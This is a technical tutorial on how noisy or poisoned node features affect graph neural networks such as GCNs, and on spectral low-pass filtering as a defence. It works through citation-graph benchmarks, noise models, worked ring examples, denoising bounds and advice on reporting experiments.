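# Noisy and poisoned node features in graph neural networks, and spectral filtering as a defence

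## Graphs, node features and frequencies

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model for data that form a network of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). A common task is node classification, which means predicting a category for every node when only a few nodes have a known one. The model uses the links and the node features, a vector of numbers attached to each node. If the nodes are papers, for example, the features can record which dictionary words each paper contains. Each prediction depends on the features of the node and its neighbours, so an error in one node's features can affect the predictions for others. One family of defences, borrowed from signal processing, treats each feature as a signal on the graph, splits it into parts that vary slowly or sharply between linked nodes, and weakens the parts that hold more noise than information.

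### A citation graph with few labels

The usual test case is Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 links. Each paper belongs to one of seven subject classes and has 1,433 features, each of which is 1 if the paper contains a particular dictionary word and 0 if it does not. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, set the pattern for many later experiments. They ignored the direction of citations, trained on 20 labels per class (140 papers, about 5% of the graph), used 500 more labelled papers to choose settings, and measured accuracy on another 1,000. They also rescaled each feature vector. If the entries are scaled to sum to one, a paper with 20 dictionary words has 1/20 at each of them, and one false extra word lowers each true entry to 1/21.

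During training, the model has access to the features of every paper, including the test papers, and lacks only the test papers' labels. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls this the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, the model must handle nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. A bad feature vector on an unlabelled paper can alter the trained model in the transductive setting through a labelled neighbour.

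Node features can be wrong by accident or deliberately falsified. The dictionary may lack the one term that identifies a paper's subject, or the database may hold only the paper's abstract. Software that extracts text from scanned pages misreads words. On a trading platform, people write their own profiles, so a fraudster has an incentive to write one that looks like an honest customer's.

### The graph convolutional network

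Let X be the table with one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever a link joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The diagonal matrix D holds each node's degree, the number of its links, and I is the identity matrix. One layer of the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling computes

H′ = ReLU(Â H W), where Â = (D + I)^(−1/2) (A + I) (D + I)^(−1/2).

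H is the layer's input, which for the first layer is X. The matrix W contains the learned weights and mixes the features within each node, in the same way at every node. Only Â moves information across links. Adding I to A gives each node a link to itself (a self-loop), so the sum includes the node's own features as well as its neighbours'. The degree factors divide what node j contributes to node i by √((dᵢ + 1)(dⱼ + 1)), where d is the degree. Without them, heavily cited papers would accumulate far larger numbers than rarely cited ones. ReLU replaces negative values with zero.

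A layer therefore averages over the neighbourhood and then reweights, though "averages" is slightly loose: the weights need not sum to one where neighbouring nodes have different degrees. Kipf and Welling stacked two layers,

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁),

where softmax turns each node's scores into class probabilities. Training adjusts W₀ and W₁ until the labelled papers get high probability for their true classes. With two layers, a prediction depends on features up to two links away.

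In a ring of four papers, for example, the links are 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1. Every paper has degree 2, so each non-zero entry of Â equals 1/3, and multiplying by Â replaces each paper's value with the plain average of its own value and its two neighbours' values. A word that occurs only in paper 1, written (1, 0, 0, 0), becomes (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3).

### Patterns and their frequencies

The same operation has a second description, which starts from the normalised graph Laplacian

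L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2).

On the ring, L takes each paper's value and subtracts the average of its two neighbours' values, so it measures how much neighbouring values differ. An eigenvector of L is a pattern of values that L only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Chung's textbook chapter *Eigenvalues and the Laplacian of a graph* gives the eigenvalues of a ring of n nodes as 1 − cos(2πk/n) for k = 0, …, n − 1. For four nodes, they are 0, 1, 1 and 2 in increasing order.

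| Pattern on papers 1 to 4 | Eigenvalue | Links joining opposite signs |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1)/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1)/2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1, −1, 1)/2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1)/2 | 2 | 4 |

The constant pattern, which has the same value all the way round the ring, has the lowest frequency. The alternating pattern has the highest, because each paper's value is opposite to those of both its neighbours. The eigenvalue 1 occurs twice, and other pairs of patterns would work equally well for it.

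This ordering is why the eigenvalues of L are called graph frequencies. For any signal x, xᵀLx equals the sum over all links of (xᵢ/√dᵢ − xⱼ/√dⱼ)², and for an eigenvector of length one that sum is its eigenvalue. Patterns with low eigenvalues therefore change little between neighbours, while those with high eigenvalues change sharply. Shuman, Narang and colleagues (2012), in *The Emerging Field of Signal Processing on Graphs*, counted the eigenvectors' sign changes across links in a random sensor network and found that the number generally increases with the eigenvalue there too. Chung proves that all eigenvalues of L lie between 0 and 2. The value 2 appears only if some connected part of the graph splits into two groups with every link running between them, as the odd and even papers of the ring do.

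The zero-frequency pattern of L is proportional to the square root of each node's degree, so it is constant on the ring, where all degrees are equal, but not on citation graphs, where degrees vary. "Smooth" here means that neighbouring nodes have similar values after each value is divided by the square root of its node's degree.

Let U be the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors. The graph Fourier transform of a signal x is Uᵀx, which lists how much of each pattern x contains, and multiplying that list by U gives x back. If only papers 1 and 2, which are linked, contain a word, the signal is (1, 1, 0, 0) and its transform is also (1, 1, 0, 0), with nothing at frequency 2. If only papers 1 and 3, which are not linked, contain the word, the signal is (1, 0, 1, 0) and its transform is (1, 0, 0, 1), with half of its energy (the sum of squares) at frequency 2, the highest. The word occurs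 in two papers in both cases, so the transforms differ only because of where those papers are on the graph.

### Filters, and how to avoid computing eigenvectors

A spectral filter turns x into

y = U g(Λ) Uᵀ x,

where Λ is the diagonal matrix of graph frequencies. Uᵀ splits the signal into patterns, the function g multiplies the component at each frequency λ by g(λ), and U reassembles the result. The function g is the filter response. A low-pass filter has a response that keeps low frequencies and weakens high ones.

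On the ring, the GCN's Â equals I − (2/3)L, so its response is g(λ) = 1 − 2λ/3, which is 1, 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3 at the four frequencies. For the word that occurs only in paper 1, the transform is 1/2 at all four frequencies. The filter changes these values to 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and −1/6, and inverting the transform gives (1/3, 1/3, 0, 1/3), the same result as averaging over neighbours gave earlier.

For a large graph the route through U is expensive. Computing U takes on the order of n³ operations, and the matrix has n² entries, which comes to 7.3 million for Cora and 389 million for PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers. Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Graphs with Fast Localized Spectral Filtering*, avoided U by restricting g to polynomials. The columns of U are orthonormal, so UᵀU = I, and therefore L² = UΛUᵀUΛUᵀ = UΛ²Uᵀ. The same cancellation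 works for every power. If g(λ) = a₀ + a₁λ + a₂λ² + …, then

U g(Λ) Uᵀ x = a₀x + a₁Lx + a₂L²x + …

and no eigenvector remains on the right. A computer multiplies x by L, multiplies the result by L again, and so on, at a cost proportional to the number of links times the highest power K. Each multiplication moves information across one link, which means that the output at a node depends only on nodes at most K links away.

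Spectral and spatial convolution are therefore the same operation whenever the filter is a polynomial. For instance, a filter that keeps only the constant pattern on the ring must equal 1 at frequency 0 and 0 at frequencies 1 and 2, as g(λ) = 1 − 3λ/2 + λ²/2 does. This filter replaces each paper's value with the average of all four, and it needs the second power because the opposite corner is two links away. A real graph has far more distinct frequencies, so a low-degree polynomial can only change gradually across them, and a sharp cut-off requires many powers and a wide neighbourhood.

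Defferrard and colleagues wrote the polynomial in terms of Chebyshev polynomials, which follow the recurrence T₀(t) = 1, T₁(t) = t, Tₖ(t) = 2t Tₖ₋₁(t) − Tₖ₋₂(t), which is stable on the interval from −1 to 1. To fit the frequencies into that interval, they replaced L with M = 2L/λ_max − I, where λ_max is the largest frequency. The filter becomes θ₀x + θ₁T₁(M)x + θ₂T₂(M)x + …, where the coefficients θ are learned during training. The averaging filter on the ring has θ₀ = 1/4, θ₁ = −1/2 and θ₂ = 1/4.

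Kipf and Welling derived the GCN by keeping only the first two terms of this series, setting λ_max to 2 and tying the two coefficients to a single parameter θ. This gives θ(I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2))x, a filter with response θ(2 − λ). The matrix in brackets can have eigenvalues as large as 2, so repeated layers could make values explode. They therefore replaced it with Â. The result is a first-degree filter whose shape is fixed before training, so the layer learns W but not which frequencies to keep.

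The self-loops matter to that shape. NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, pointed out that the normalised adjacency matrix without them has the response 1 − λ. On the ring this equals −1 at frequency 2, so the alternating pattern would come through at full strength with its signs reversed, where the self-loops cut it to a third. They proved that adding self-loops shrinks every non-zero frequency. (On a graph with unequal degrees, the response of Â is 1 − λ measured on the frequencies of its own Laplacian, I − Â. It is no longer an exact function of L.)

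### Why class information sits at low frequencies

A low-pass filter helps a classifier only if the low frequencies hold information about the classes. On citation graphs they largely do, because of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. In *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020) measured homophily as the fraction h of links that join two nodes of the same class, and found values of 0.81 for Cora, 0.80 for PubMed and 0.74 for Citeseer, a third citation graph.

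A class can be represented by a signal y that is 1 on its members and 0 on all other nodes. With the unnormalised Laplacian D − A, yᵀ(D − A)y is the sum of (yᵢ − yⱼ)² over the links, which equals the number of links that cross the class boundary. When few links cross it, y has little energy at high frequencies. Zhu and colleagues proved the general version: of two 0/1 label vectors on a graph, the one with lower h has more high-frequency energy. Their theorem concerns D − A. The normalised Laplacian L weights nodes by degree, so the result is a good guide for L but isn't guaranteed to hold.

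Smooth labels do not guarantee smooth features, so whether the features are smooth has to be tested. NT and Maehara rebuilt the features of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed from only their lowest frequencies, then trained an ordinary two-layer network on the rebuilt features without giving it the links. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest fifth of the spectrum. On Cora, adding the higher frequencies only lowered accuracy.

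When homophily is weak, using the links can make classification less accurate. Zhu and colleagues built artificial versions of Cora with adjustable homophily h. At h = 0.7, a GCN classified 84.5% of test nodes correctly, compared with 71.7% for a network that ignored the links. At h = 0.1, the GCN's accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 74.9% for the network without links. High homophily does not guarantee a large gain. On the real PubMed graph, with about half the nodes labelled for training, the GCN scored 87.4% and the network without links 86.7%, presumably because the words alone are enough to classify most papers.

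### Poisoning and evasion, accident and attack

The harm from a corrupted feature depends on when the corruption occurs. In poisoning, the corruption is present during training, so the model's weights adapt to bad data. In evasion, it appears only when the trained model is used, so the weights come from clean data and stay fixed. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018), the first study of attacks on graphs with node features, covered both kinds of attack and changed features as well as links.

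Poisoning is harder for an attacker than evasion. *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) formulates evasion as a search through a permitted set of changed graphs for the one that maximises the attacker's objective at fixed weights. A poisoner must also predict what weights training will produce from the changed graph, which means working through the training procedure or settling for changes designed for evasion. In the transductive setting, an attacker can poison the model without changing a labelled node, for example by changing the words of a test paper before training.

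Feature corruption can be random or chosen by an attacker. Random binary poisoning flips randomly selected 0/1 features before training. White noise adds an independent random number of equal variance to every node. Since U only rotates the signal, the noise has the same expected energy at every graph frequency, so a low-pass filter can remove much of it. An attacker can instead concentrate the change at frequencies the filter preserves. For example, adding the same amount to one feature of all four papers on the ring puts the entire change at frequency 0, where the GCN's response is 1, so the filter does not reduce it.

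## Setting up the test: the graphs and the ways to corrupt their features

Measuring the harm from bad features requires a graph with known classes and a repeatable way to corrupt its feature table. Published procedures differ so much that, in a citation graph, "5% noise" can mean that 95% of papers are untouched or that nearly every paper has more false words than true ones.

### The citation graphs

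Most tests use Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. Some add ogbn-arxiv, a much larger graph of papers from the Open Graph Benchmark, a public collection of test graphs. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *How Framelets Enhance Graph Neural Networks*, used all four to test a network that splits features into frequency bands. They listed these sizes and standard splits:

| | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | ogbn-arxiv |
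|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 | 169,343 |
| Links | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 | 1,166,243 |
| Features per paper | 1,433 | 3,703 | 500 | 128 |
| Type of feature | 0/1 words | 0/1 words | weighted words | text embedding |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 | 40 |
| Training papers | 140 | 120 | 60 | 90,941 |
| Validation papers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 29,799 |
| Test papers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 48,603 |

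Citeseer papers contain 32 dictionary words on average, according to *Feature-Attention Graph Convolutional Networks for Noise Resilient Learning* (2019). PubMed's features are TF-IDF weights between 0 and 1, which rise with how often a word occurs in the paper and fall with how many papers contain it. In ogbn-arxiv, each paper has 128 features computed from embeddings (learned numerical representations) of the words in its title and abstract, as *Graph as a feature* (2024) explains. Flipping a feature between 0 and 1 therefore makes sense only on Cora and Citeseer, whose features are binary.

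Cora's original features are not perfectly clean. *Dimensional Reweighting Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found that the dictionary consists of word stems that occur at least ten times in the collection. It also found 32 duplicates among the 2,708 papers, and 1,145 papers (42.3%) that have their own class label among their words. Deleting a label word probably does more harm than deleting a random one. If an experimenter corrupts one copy of a duplicated paper, a clean copy may remain elsewhere in the graph.

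Copies of the same dataset also differ. The *Dataset Cheatsheet* for PyTorch Geometric, a widely used software library, lists 10,556 edges for Cora because the library stores each link in both directions. That makes 5,278 links rather than 5,429, presumably because two papers that cite each other share one link. *TAGLAS* (2024) includes Cora with the original titles and abstracts, but its test set has 2,068 papers because its compilers could not easily match the papers to the original split. *Graph as a feature* reports that online copies of PubMed differ in the row order of the feature table. If the rows no longer match the nodes, each paper has another paper's words before anyone adds noise.

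### Bibliographic graphs and meta-paths

Some bibliographic datasets contain several types of node. *Quasi-Framelets* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) uses a subset of DBLP, a computer science bibliography. The subset has 4,057 authors, 14,328 papers, 20 conferences and 8,789 terms as nodes, and the task is to assign each author to one of four research areas. A GCN takes nodes of a single type, so the experimenter first has to convert the data into graphs whose nodes are all authors.

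A meta-path does this by specifying a chain of node types. The meta-path author–paper–author (APA) links two authors if they wrote a paper together. Let B have a row per author and a column per paper, with a 1 wherever the author wrote the paper. Entry (i, j) of BBᵀ is the number of papers that authors i and j share. Setting the diagonal to 0 and every other non-zero entry to 1 gives an adjacency matrix. Yang and colleagues also linked authors who had published at the same conference (APCPA) or used the same term (APTPA), which made three graphs on the same 4,057 authors. All three graphs share one feature table, built from each author's keywords, so corrupting an author's features affects every graph.

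Their second bibliographic dataset, ACM, has 3,025 papers, 5,835 authors and 56 subjects. Here the nodes to classify are the papers, which belong to databases, wireless communication or data mining. Two papers are linked if they share an author (PAP) or a subject (PSP). In a third dataset, IMDB, the nodes to classify are 4,780 films, and two films are linked if they share an actor or a director.

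The dataset table in *Quasi-Framelets* mistakenly gives DBLP, IMDB and ACM the sizes of Cora (2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges), Citeseer (3,327 and 4,732) and PubMed (19,717 and 44,338), respectively. The sizes given above come from the paper's text. The table's edge count for DBLP is far too low for the conference graph. If each of the 4,057 authors published at only one of the 20 conferences, and the conferences were equally popular, each conference would link about 203 authors to one another. That already makes more than 409,000 edges, and a less even split would make more. Authors in this graph therefore have at least 200 neighbours on average, compared with about four for papers in Cora, so averaging over neighbours cancels much more independent noise.

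Several other graphs are also called "DBLP", so a score on "DBLP" is hard to interpret without the node count. PyTorch Geometric has one with 17,716 nodes, and *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one with 14,376.

### Procedures for corrupting features

The simplest procedure adds Gaussian noise, X′ = X + σE, where each entry of E is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. This noise is white, meaning that its expected energy is the same, σ², in every pattern on the graph, so a filter that discards half the patterns removes half of the expected noise energy.

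Random binary flips change each 0 to 1, or 1 to 0, independently with probability p. An entry x then has the expected value

(1 − 2p)x + p

and the variance p(1 − p), whether x was 0 or 1. At p = 0.05, flipping therefore shrinks the true signal by 10%, adds 0.05 to every entry on average, and adds white noise with a standard deviation of 0.22. The added constant lies mainly at low frequencies, so a low-pass filter keeps most of it, but it is the same for every paper and says nothing about class. At p = 0.5 the factor 1 − 2p is zero and the features hold no information at all. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the links.

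Masking sets randomly chosen entries to 0, as when a database omits part of a text. On 0/1 features, it can remove words from a paper but never add them. The error depends on the signal, because only papers that contain a word can lose it. The error spreads over low and high frequencies, though not exactly evenly. Masking a whole column instead removes the word from every paper, so the error has exactly the frequency content of the lost signal.

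An experimenter can also replace or permute whole rows. Navarro, Azizpour and Segarra (2026) did both in *Adaptive Node Feature Selection for Graph Neural Networks*. In one test they replaced the entire feature table with white Gaussian noise. In another they shuffled the rows, so that each paper received the features of a randomly chosen paper. Shuffling preserves how many papers contain each word but destroys the word's relation to the graph, so a smooth signal becomes white apart from its mean. On the ring of four papers, for example, a word in two papers has an energy of 2. Half of this stays at frequency 0 wherever the two papers are. Averaged over all placements, the other half divides equally among the remaining three patterns.

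Yang and colleagues also built noise that contains only high frequencies. They sorted the eigenvectors of L from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, kept the first F, and added

n = U[:,1:F] w,

where U[:,1:F] denotes those F columns and w holds F random numbers from a normal distribution. They set F to 100 or 500, out of Cora's 2,708 patterns, and the standard deviation of w to 5, 10 or 20. A filter that removes exactly those frequencies removes all of this noise. The experiment therefore tests whether a filter cuts where its designer intended, and says little about noise whose frequencies the designer doesn't know. The same recipe with the smallest eigenvalues would produce noise that a low-pass filter keeps.

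Yang and colleagues describe w as a single column, so n has one number per paper. If they added the same n to all 1,433 word columns, a GCN could cancel it without any spectral filter by learning weights that sum to zero over the words. Drawing a new w for each column prevents this.

### What 5% noise does to Cora

NetSet, a collection of graph datasets hosted by Télécom Paris, counts 49,216 word occurrences in Cora's feature table. Divided among 2,708 papers, that makes 18.17 ones per paper and 1,414.83 zeros. Flipping 5% of all entries has very unequal effects on the two:

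- true words lost per paper: 0.05 × 18.17 = 0.91
- false words added per paper: 0.05 × 1,414.83 = 70.74

The average paper ends up with 88 words, of which 17.3 are true. So about four out of five words in the corrupted table are false, though 95% of the entries are still correct. Masking 5% of the 1s would remove the same 0.91 words from each paper and add none. A given flip rate corrupts Citeseer more than Cora because Citeseer's dictionary is larger. A Citeseer paper with 32 words loses 1.6 of them and gains about 184 false words, which leaves 14% of its words true.

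Corrupting 5% of the nodes is a different experiment, which affects about 135 papers and leaves the other 2,573 unchanged. It also requires a second parameter, the amount of damage to each chosen paper. Replacing every entry in a chosen row with the result of a coin toss gives a row with about 716 ones, only nine of which were there originally. Doing this to every chosen row changes 2.5% of the table's entries, half as many as in the first experiment, all within 135 rows. The damage still reaches other papers through the links. If a paper has four neighbours, there is a 23% chance that the paper or at least one of its neighbours is corrupt.

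Row normalisation, which Kipf and Welling applied before training, has different effects in the two cases. With 5% of entries flipped, scaling each row to sum to one lowers a true word's value from about 1/18 to 1/88 but leaves the ratio of true to false words unchanged. If the model was trained on clean data and the flips are introduced only later, its weights were fitted to true entries about five times larger than the ones it now receives.

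Normalisation helps when 5% of nodes are corrupted. A clean paper might have four neighbours, one of them corrupt. If the GCN weights all five rows (the paper's own and its neighbours') equally, then without normalisation the corrupt row supplies 716 of about 789 ones in the sum, or 91%. With normalisation, every row sums to one, so the corrupt row supplies 20%. Two experimenters who corrupt the same nodes can therefore get very different results if only one of them normalises.

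### Why noise levels are hard to compare

It is often unclear what a noise level for binary features measures. Yang and colleagues define it as the percentage of poisoned nodes, but do not state how many entries they change on each node. Zheng and colleagues define it as the proportion of distorted nodes, but they list noise ratios from 0.1 to 2, and a proportion cannot exceed 1. For links, they define the ratio as the number of links after corruption divided by the number before. If they counted words in the same way, a ratio of 2 would mean twice as many words per paper, which is much milder than flipping 5% of entries.

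Gaussian levels look easier to compare, since each is a standard deviation or a multiple of one. But the effect depends on the scale of the features. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, for instance, normalised the features first and then added noise of unit variance multiplied by a factor ψ. The published levels are:

| Experiment | Graph | Stated noise level |
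|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Cora | standard deviation 5, 10, 20 |
| Yang and colleagues | PubMed | 5, 10, 20 "%" in the table; standard deviation 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 in the text |
| Zheng and colleagues | PubMed | standard deviation 0.005 to 0.15 |
| Abbahaddou and colleagues | Cora, PubMed and others | ψ = 0.5, 1.0 after normalisation |
| Guo and colleagues | 25 graphs | 0.1 to 2.0 times each feature's own standard deviation |

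The text and table in *Quasi-Framelets* agree on the PubMed noise levels if "%" means hundredths of a unit. A level of "5" on PubMed is then a standard deviation of 0.05, a hundredth of what "5" means on Cora. If the table instead gives plain standard deviations, the PubMed noise was a hundred times stronger than the text indicates. The published description is not clear enough to determine which is right.

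The noise levels used on Cora are very large relative to the data. An average Cora word occurs in 34 of the 2,708 papers, so its column of zeros and ones has a standard deviation of about 0.11. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 is about 45 times that, and the ratio is even higher if the experimenter normalises the rows before adding the noise. The same standard deviation can also mean different amounts of noise within a single study. In the high-frequency noise, a standard deviation of 5 applies to the F coefficients rather than to the papers. Spread over 2,708 papers, it comes to about 0.96 per paper for F = 100 and 2.1 for F = 500.

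The best remedy is to scale the noise to each feature, as Guo and colleagues do:

x_noisy = x + σ_rel · s ⊙ ε.

Here s lists the standard deviation of each feature in the training set, ε is standard normal noise, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. At σ_rel = 1, the noise in a feature has the same variance as the feature itself, whatever its units. This also puts flips and Gaussian noise on a common scale. Flipping 5% of Cora's entries adds fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.22, or σ_rel ≈ 2 for an average word, which matches the strongest setting that Guo and colleagues used. (The comparison leaves out the shrunken signal and the added constant.)

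Guo and colleagues' formula needs one change for sparse word features. In the transductive setting, where the features of all papers are available anyway, it is better to compute s from the whole graph than from the training set. Guo and colleagues used text embeddings of 768 numbers, which vary from paper to paper. A word, however, may be absent from every training paper, in which case its training-set standard deviation is zero and it receives no noise. On Cora's standard split, which has 140 training papers, the chance of this is about one in six for an average word and about 60% for a word found in only ten papers.

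### What to report

A reader needs to know the noise formula, what the noise level measures, and whether the noise was added before or after normalisation. Several other choices can change the result as much as the noise does.

- Which nodes are corrupted, and when? Guo and colleagues train on clean data, freeze the model and add noise only at inference, so their results concern evasion. In a poisoning test the report should say whether the noise covers the training, validation and test papers alike. Clean validation features give the defender a sample of undamaged data that a real victim of poisoning may not have.

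- Who sets the defence's threshold, and on what data? In their noise experiments, Zheng and colleagues searched three values (0.05, 0.1 and 0.15) for the setting that controls how many small high-frequency coefficients their network removes. If an experimenter repeats such a search at every noise level, the defence in effect knows how much noise to expect. The search also uses labels. Cora's validation set has 500 of them, more than three times as many as its training set. Undefended models should get an equally thorough search, and nobody should tune on the test papers.

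- What do the repeated runs vary? Yang and colleagues average over 10 runs and Guo and colleagues over five random seeds. In the latter case the seeds change the model's starting weights, while the noise for a given split and level comes from one fixed seed. The reported spread therefore leaves out the luck of the noise draw. It is better to vary both and report them separately.

- Which split, and which copy of the data? The default in PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.datasets.Planetoid* is the standard public split, but the same command also offers splits called "full", "random" and "geom-gcn". More training labels can make a model look more robust without any change to its defence.

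- How well does a model do without the graph? On clean data with the standard split, Zheng and colleagues list 55.1% on Cora for a network that reads only the words, against 81.5% for a GCN. On PubMed the figures are 71.4% and 79.0%. Running the words-only network on the same corrupted features shows how much of the remaining accuracy the links provide.

A model that ignores the features is just as useful for comparison, because feature noise cannot affect it. DeepWalk, which learns from random walks along the links, scored 67.2% on Cora in the same comparison. If a defended model scores lower than that on noisy features, its user would do better to discard the features. Links alone can support a high score. When Navarro and colleagues trained a GCN on PubMed with every feature replaced by noise, it still classified 76.2% of test papers correctly, compared with 88.9% with the real features.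 High accuracy under heavy noise is therefore weak evidence that a filter has recovered anything from the features.

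## What an ordinary graph convolution does to noisy features

A graph convolution averages each node's features with those of its neighbours, which reduces random feature noise even in a model not designed to be robust. This averaging also blurs the true features, so more of it is not always better. Experiments on undefended models show both effects, though some results reflect the training settings or the links as much as the noise.

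### Averaging independent noise

Suppose a paper and its d neighbours all have the same true value x for some feature, and each observed value is x plus independent noise with mean 0 and variance s². The average of the d + 1 observed values is x plus the average of the noise terms. Variances of independent terms add, and dividing a sum by d + 1 divides its variance by (d + 1)². The noise in the average therefore has variance

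(d + 1)s² / (d + 1)² = s²/(d + 1).

A Cora paper has about four neighbours, so averaging its features with theirs cuts the noise variance to about a fifth and the standard deviation to about 45% of its original value. For an author with 200 neighbours in the DBLP conference graph, the standard deviation falls to 7%. These reductions require the errors to be independent. If the same software misread the same word in all five Cora papers, the average would contain the full error.

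The GCN gains less than this where degrees are unequal, because its degree factors give little weight to a neighbour with many links. For example, a paper's only link might be to a survey article with 99 links. The GCN gives the paper's own features a weight of 1/2 and the survey's features a weight of 0.07. Relative to the signal, the noise falls by about 12%, whereas a plain average of the two papers' features would cut it by 29%.

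### Noise on the ring of four papers

On the ring of four papers, one GCN step multiplies the four frequency components by 1, 1/3, 1/3 and −1/3. White noise has an expected energy of s² in each component, or 4s² in total. After one step the total is

s²(1 + 1/9 + 1/9 + 1/9) = 4s²/3,

which is a third of the original energy, as the formula s²/(d + 1) predicts for d = 2. A second step helps much less, because neighbouring values now contain some of the same noise. It leaves 25.9% of the original energy, and a third step leaves 25.1%. No number of steps can go below 25%, since the constant component passes through unchanged every time. On a connected graph of n nodes this floor is 1/n, so repeated averaging can remove nearly all the noise from a large graph, but it also removes nearly all the differences between papers.

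If papers 1 and 2 truly contain a word, the true signal is (1, 1, 0, 0), with an energy of 1 at frequency 0 and 1 at frequency 1. After k steps the component at frequency 1 has shrunk to 3^(−k) of its true size, which adds a squared error of (1 − 3^(−k))². The remaining noise adds s²(1 + 3 · 9^(−k)). The expected squared error, summed over the four papers, is:

| Averaging steps | Error from blurring | Total error, s = 0.5 | Total error, s = 1.5 |
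|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 9.00 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 3.44 |
| 2 | 0.79 | 1.05 | 3.12 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 1.18 | 3.19 |

With the weaker noise, one step is best and two are worse than none. With the stronger noise, two steps are best.

This ring is a hard case, because half of its links join a paper that contains the word to one that does not. On a ring of 100 papers where papers 1 to 50 contain the word, one step changes the true values of only the four papers at the two borders. That step reduces the total error whenever s exceeds about 0.08, whereas on the ring of four s must exceed 0.41. Averaging is therefore most useful when linked papers have similar true features.

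### How much smoothing is too much

In 2019 NT and Maehara turned this trade-off into a bound for any graph. They assumed that the observed features X are the sum of true features X̄, which contain no frequency above some small ε, and white Gaussian noise Z. Let P = (D + I)^(−1)(A + I), which replaces each node's features with the plain average over the node and its neighbours. With probability at least 1 − δ,

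‖X̄ − PᵏX‖ ≤ √(kε) ‖X̄‖ + C √(log(1/δ) R(2k)) E‖Z‖.

The left side is the error after k averaging steps, measured in a norm that gives more weight to nodes with more links. C is a constant and E‖Z‖ is the expected size of the noise.

The first term on the right is the bias, meaning the damage to the true features. One step multiplies a component at frequency λ by 1 − λ, which removes a share λ of it. If no true component has a frequency above ε, k steps remove at most a share kε of each. The bound uses √(kε), which is larger than kε when kε is below 1, so it overstates the damage.

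The second term, the variance, is the noise that remains. R(2k) is the probability that a random walk starting at a random node is back at that node after 2k steps. It appears in the bound because it equals the average of (1 − λ)^(2k) over all frequencies, which is the share of noise energy left after k steps. On the ring, a walker who stays put, goes left or goes right with equal probability is back at the start after two steps with probability 1/3, so one GCN step leaves 1/3 of the noise energy. On graphs with few short loops, R(2k) falls roughly as 1/dᵏ for small k, where d is a typical degree.

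The bias grows slowly with k and the variance shrinks quickly, so a few steps are usually enough. For example, if ε = 0.01, the noise is as large as the signal, R(2k) = 1/5ᵏ and the remaining constants are 1, then the bound is 0.55 after one step, reaches its minimum of 0.24 after four, and then rises. With ten times as much noise, the minimum comes after eight steps. NT and Maehara proved that the number of steps they recommend grows only with the logarithm of the noise-to-signal ratio divided by ε.

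The assumption about the true features is strong. A word that occurs in a single paper on the ring has equal energy at every frequency, like white noise, and many dictionary words are rare. Averaging cannot restore such a paper's word list. The bound is more useful for describing the part of the features that predicts the class, which on citation graphs lies mostly at low frequencies. When NT and Maehara added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 or 0.05 and rebuilt the features from their lowest frequencies, the accuracy of a network that does not use the links was relatively stable.

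The order of filtering and learning also affects accuracy on noisy features. A two-layer GCN averages once, applies learned weights and ReLU, and then averages again, so it learns its first weights from features that one round of averaging has only partly cleaned. NT and Maehara compared it with a network that does all the averaging before any learning, called gfNN (graph filter neural network). As they raised the standard deviation of white noise in the citation graphs' features from 0.01 to 0.05, the GCN lost more accuracy than gfNN. Filtering first did not reduce accuracy on clean data from random splits of Cora, where gfNN scored 80.9% and the GCN 80.0%.

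### Convolution as the solution to a denoising problem

The same filters follow from asking which smooth features best explain the observed ones. A standard way to pose the question is to choose the table F that minimises

‖F − X‖² + c · tr(FᵀLF).

The first term penalises departures from the observed features. The second adds up xᵀLx over all the feature columns, so it penalises differences between neighbours, and the number c sets the balance between the two. Setting the derivative 2(F − X) + 2cLF to zero gives

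F = (I + cL)^(−1) X,

a low-pass filter with the response g(λ) = 1/(1 + cλ). NT and Maehara pointed out that the simple averaging response 1 − λ is the first-order approximation to this formula at c = 1.

The exact solution can smooth features less than a GCN step does. On the ring with c = 1, it multiplies the four components by 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/3. For the word in papers 1 and 2 and noise with s = 0.5, its expected error is 0.65, compared with 0.78 for one GCN step. The exact solution leaves slightly more noise but preserves more of the difference between the papers.

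Fu, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Graph Neural Networks from Graph Signal Denoising Perspectives*, expanded the solution as a series. With Aₙ = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) and α = c/(1 + c), it becomes

F = (1 − α)(X + αAₙX + α²Aₙ²X + …).

Each further power adds papers one link further away, with a weight that shrinks by the factor α. Raising α towards 1 provably lowers the variance and raises the bias. In a classification test, accuracy rose with α at first, then fell sharply above 0.8.

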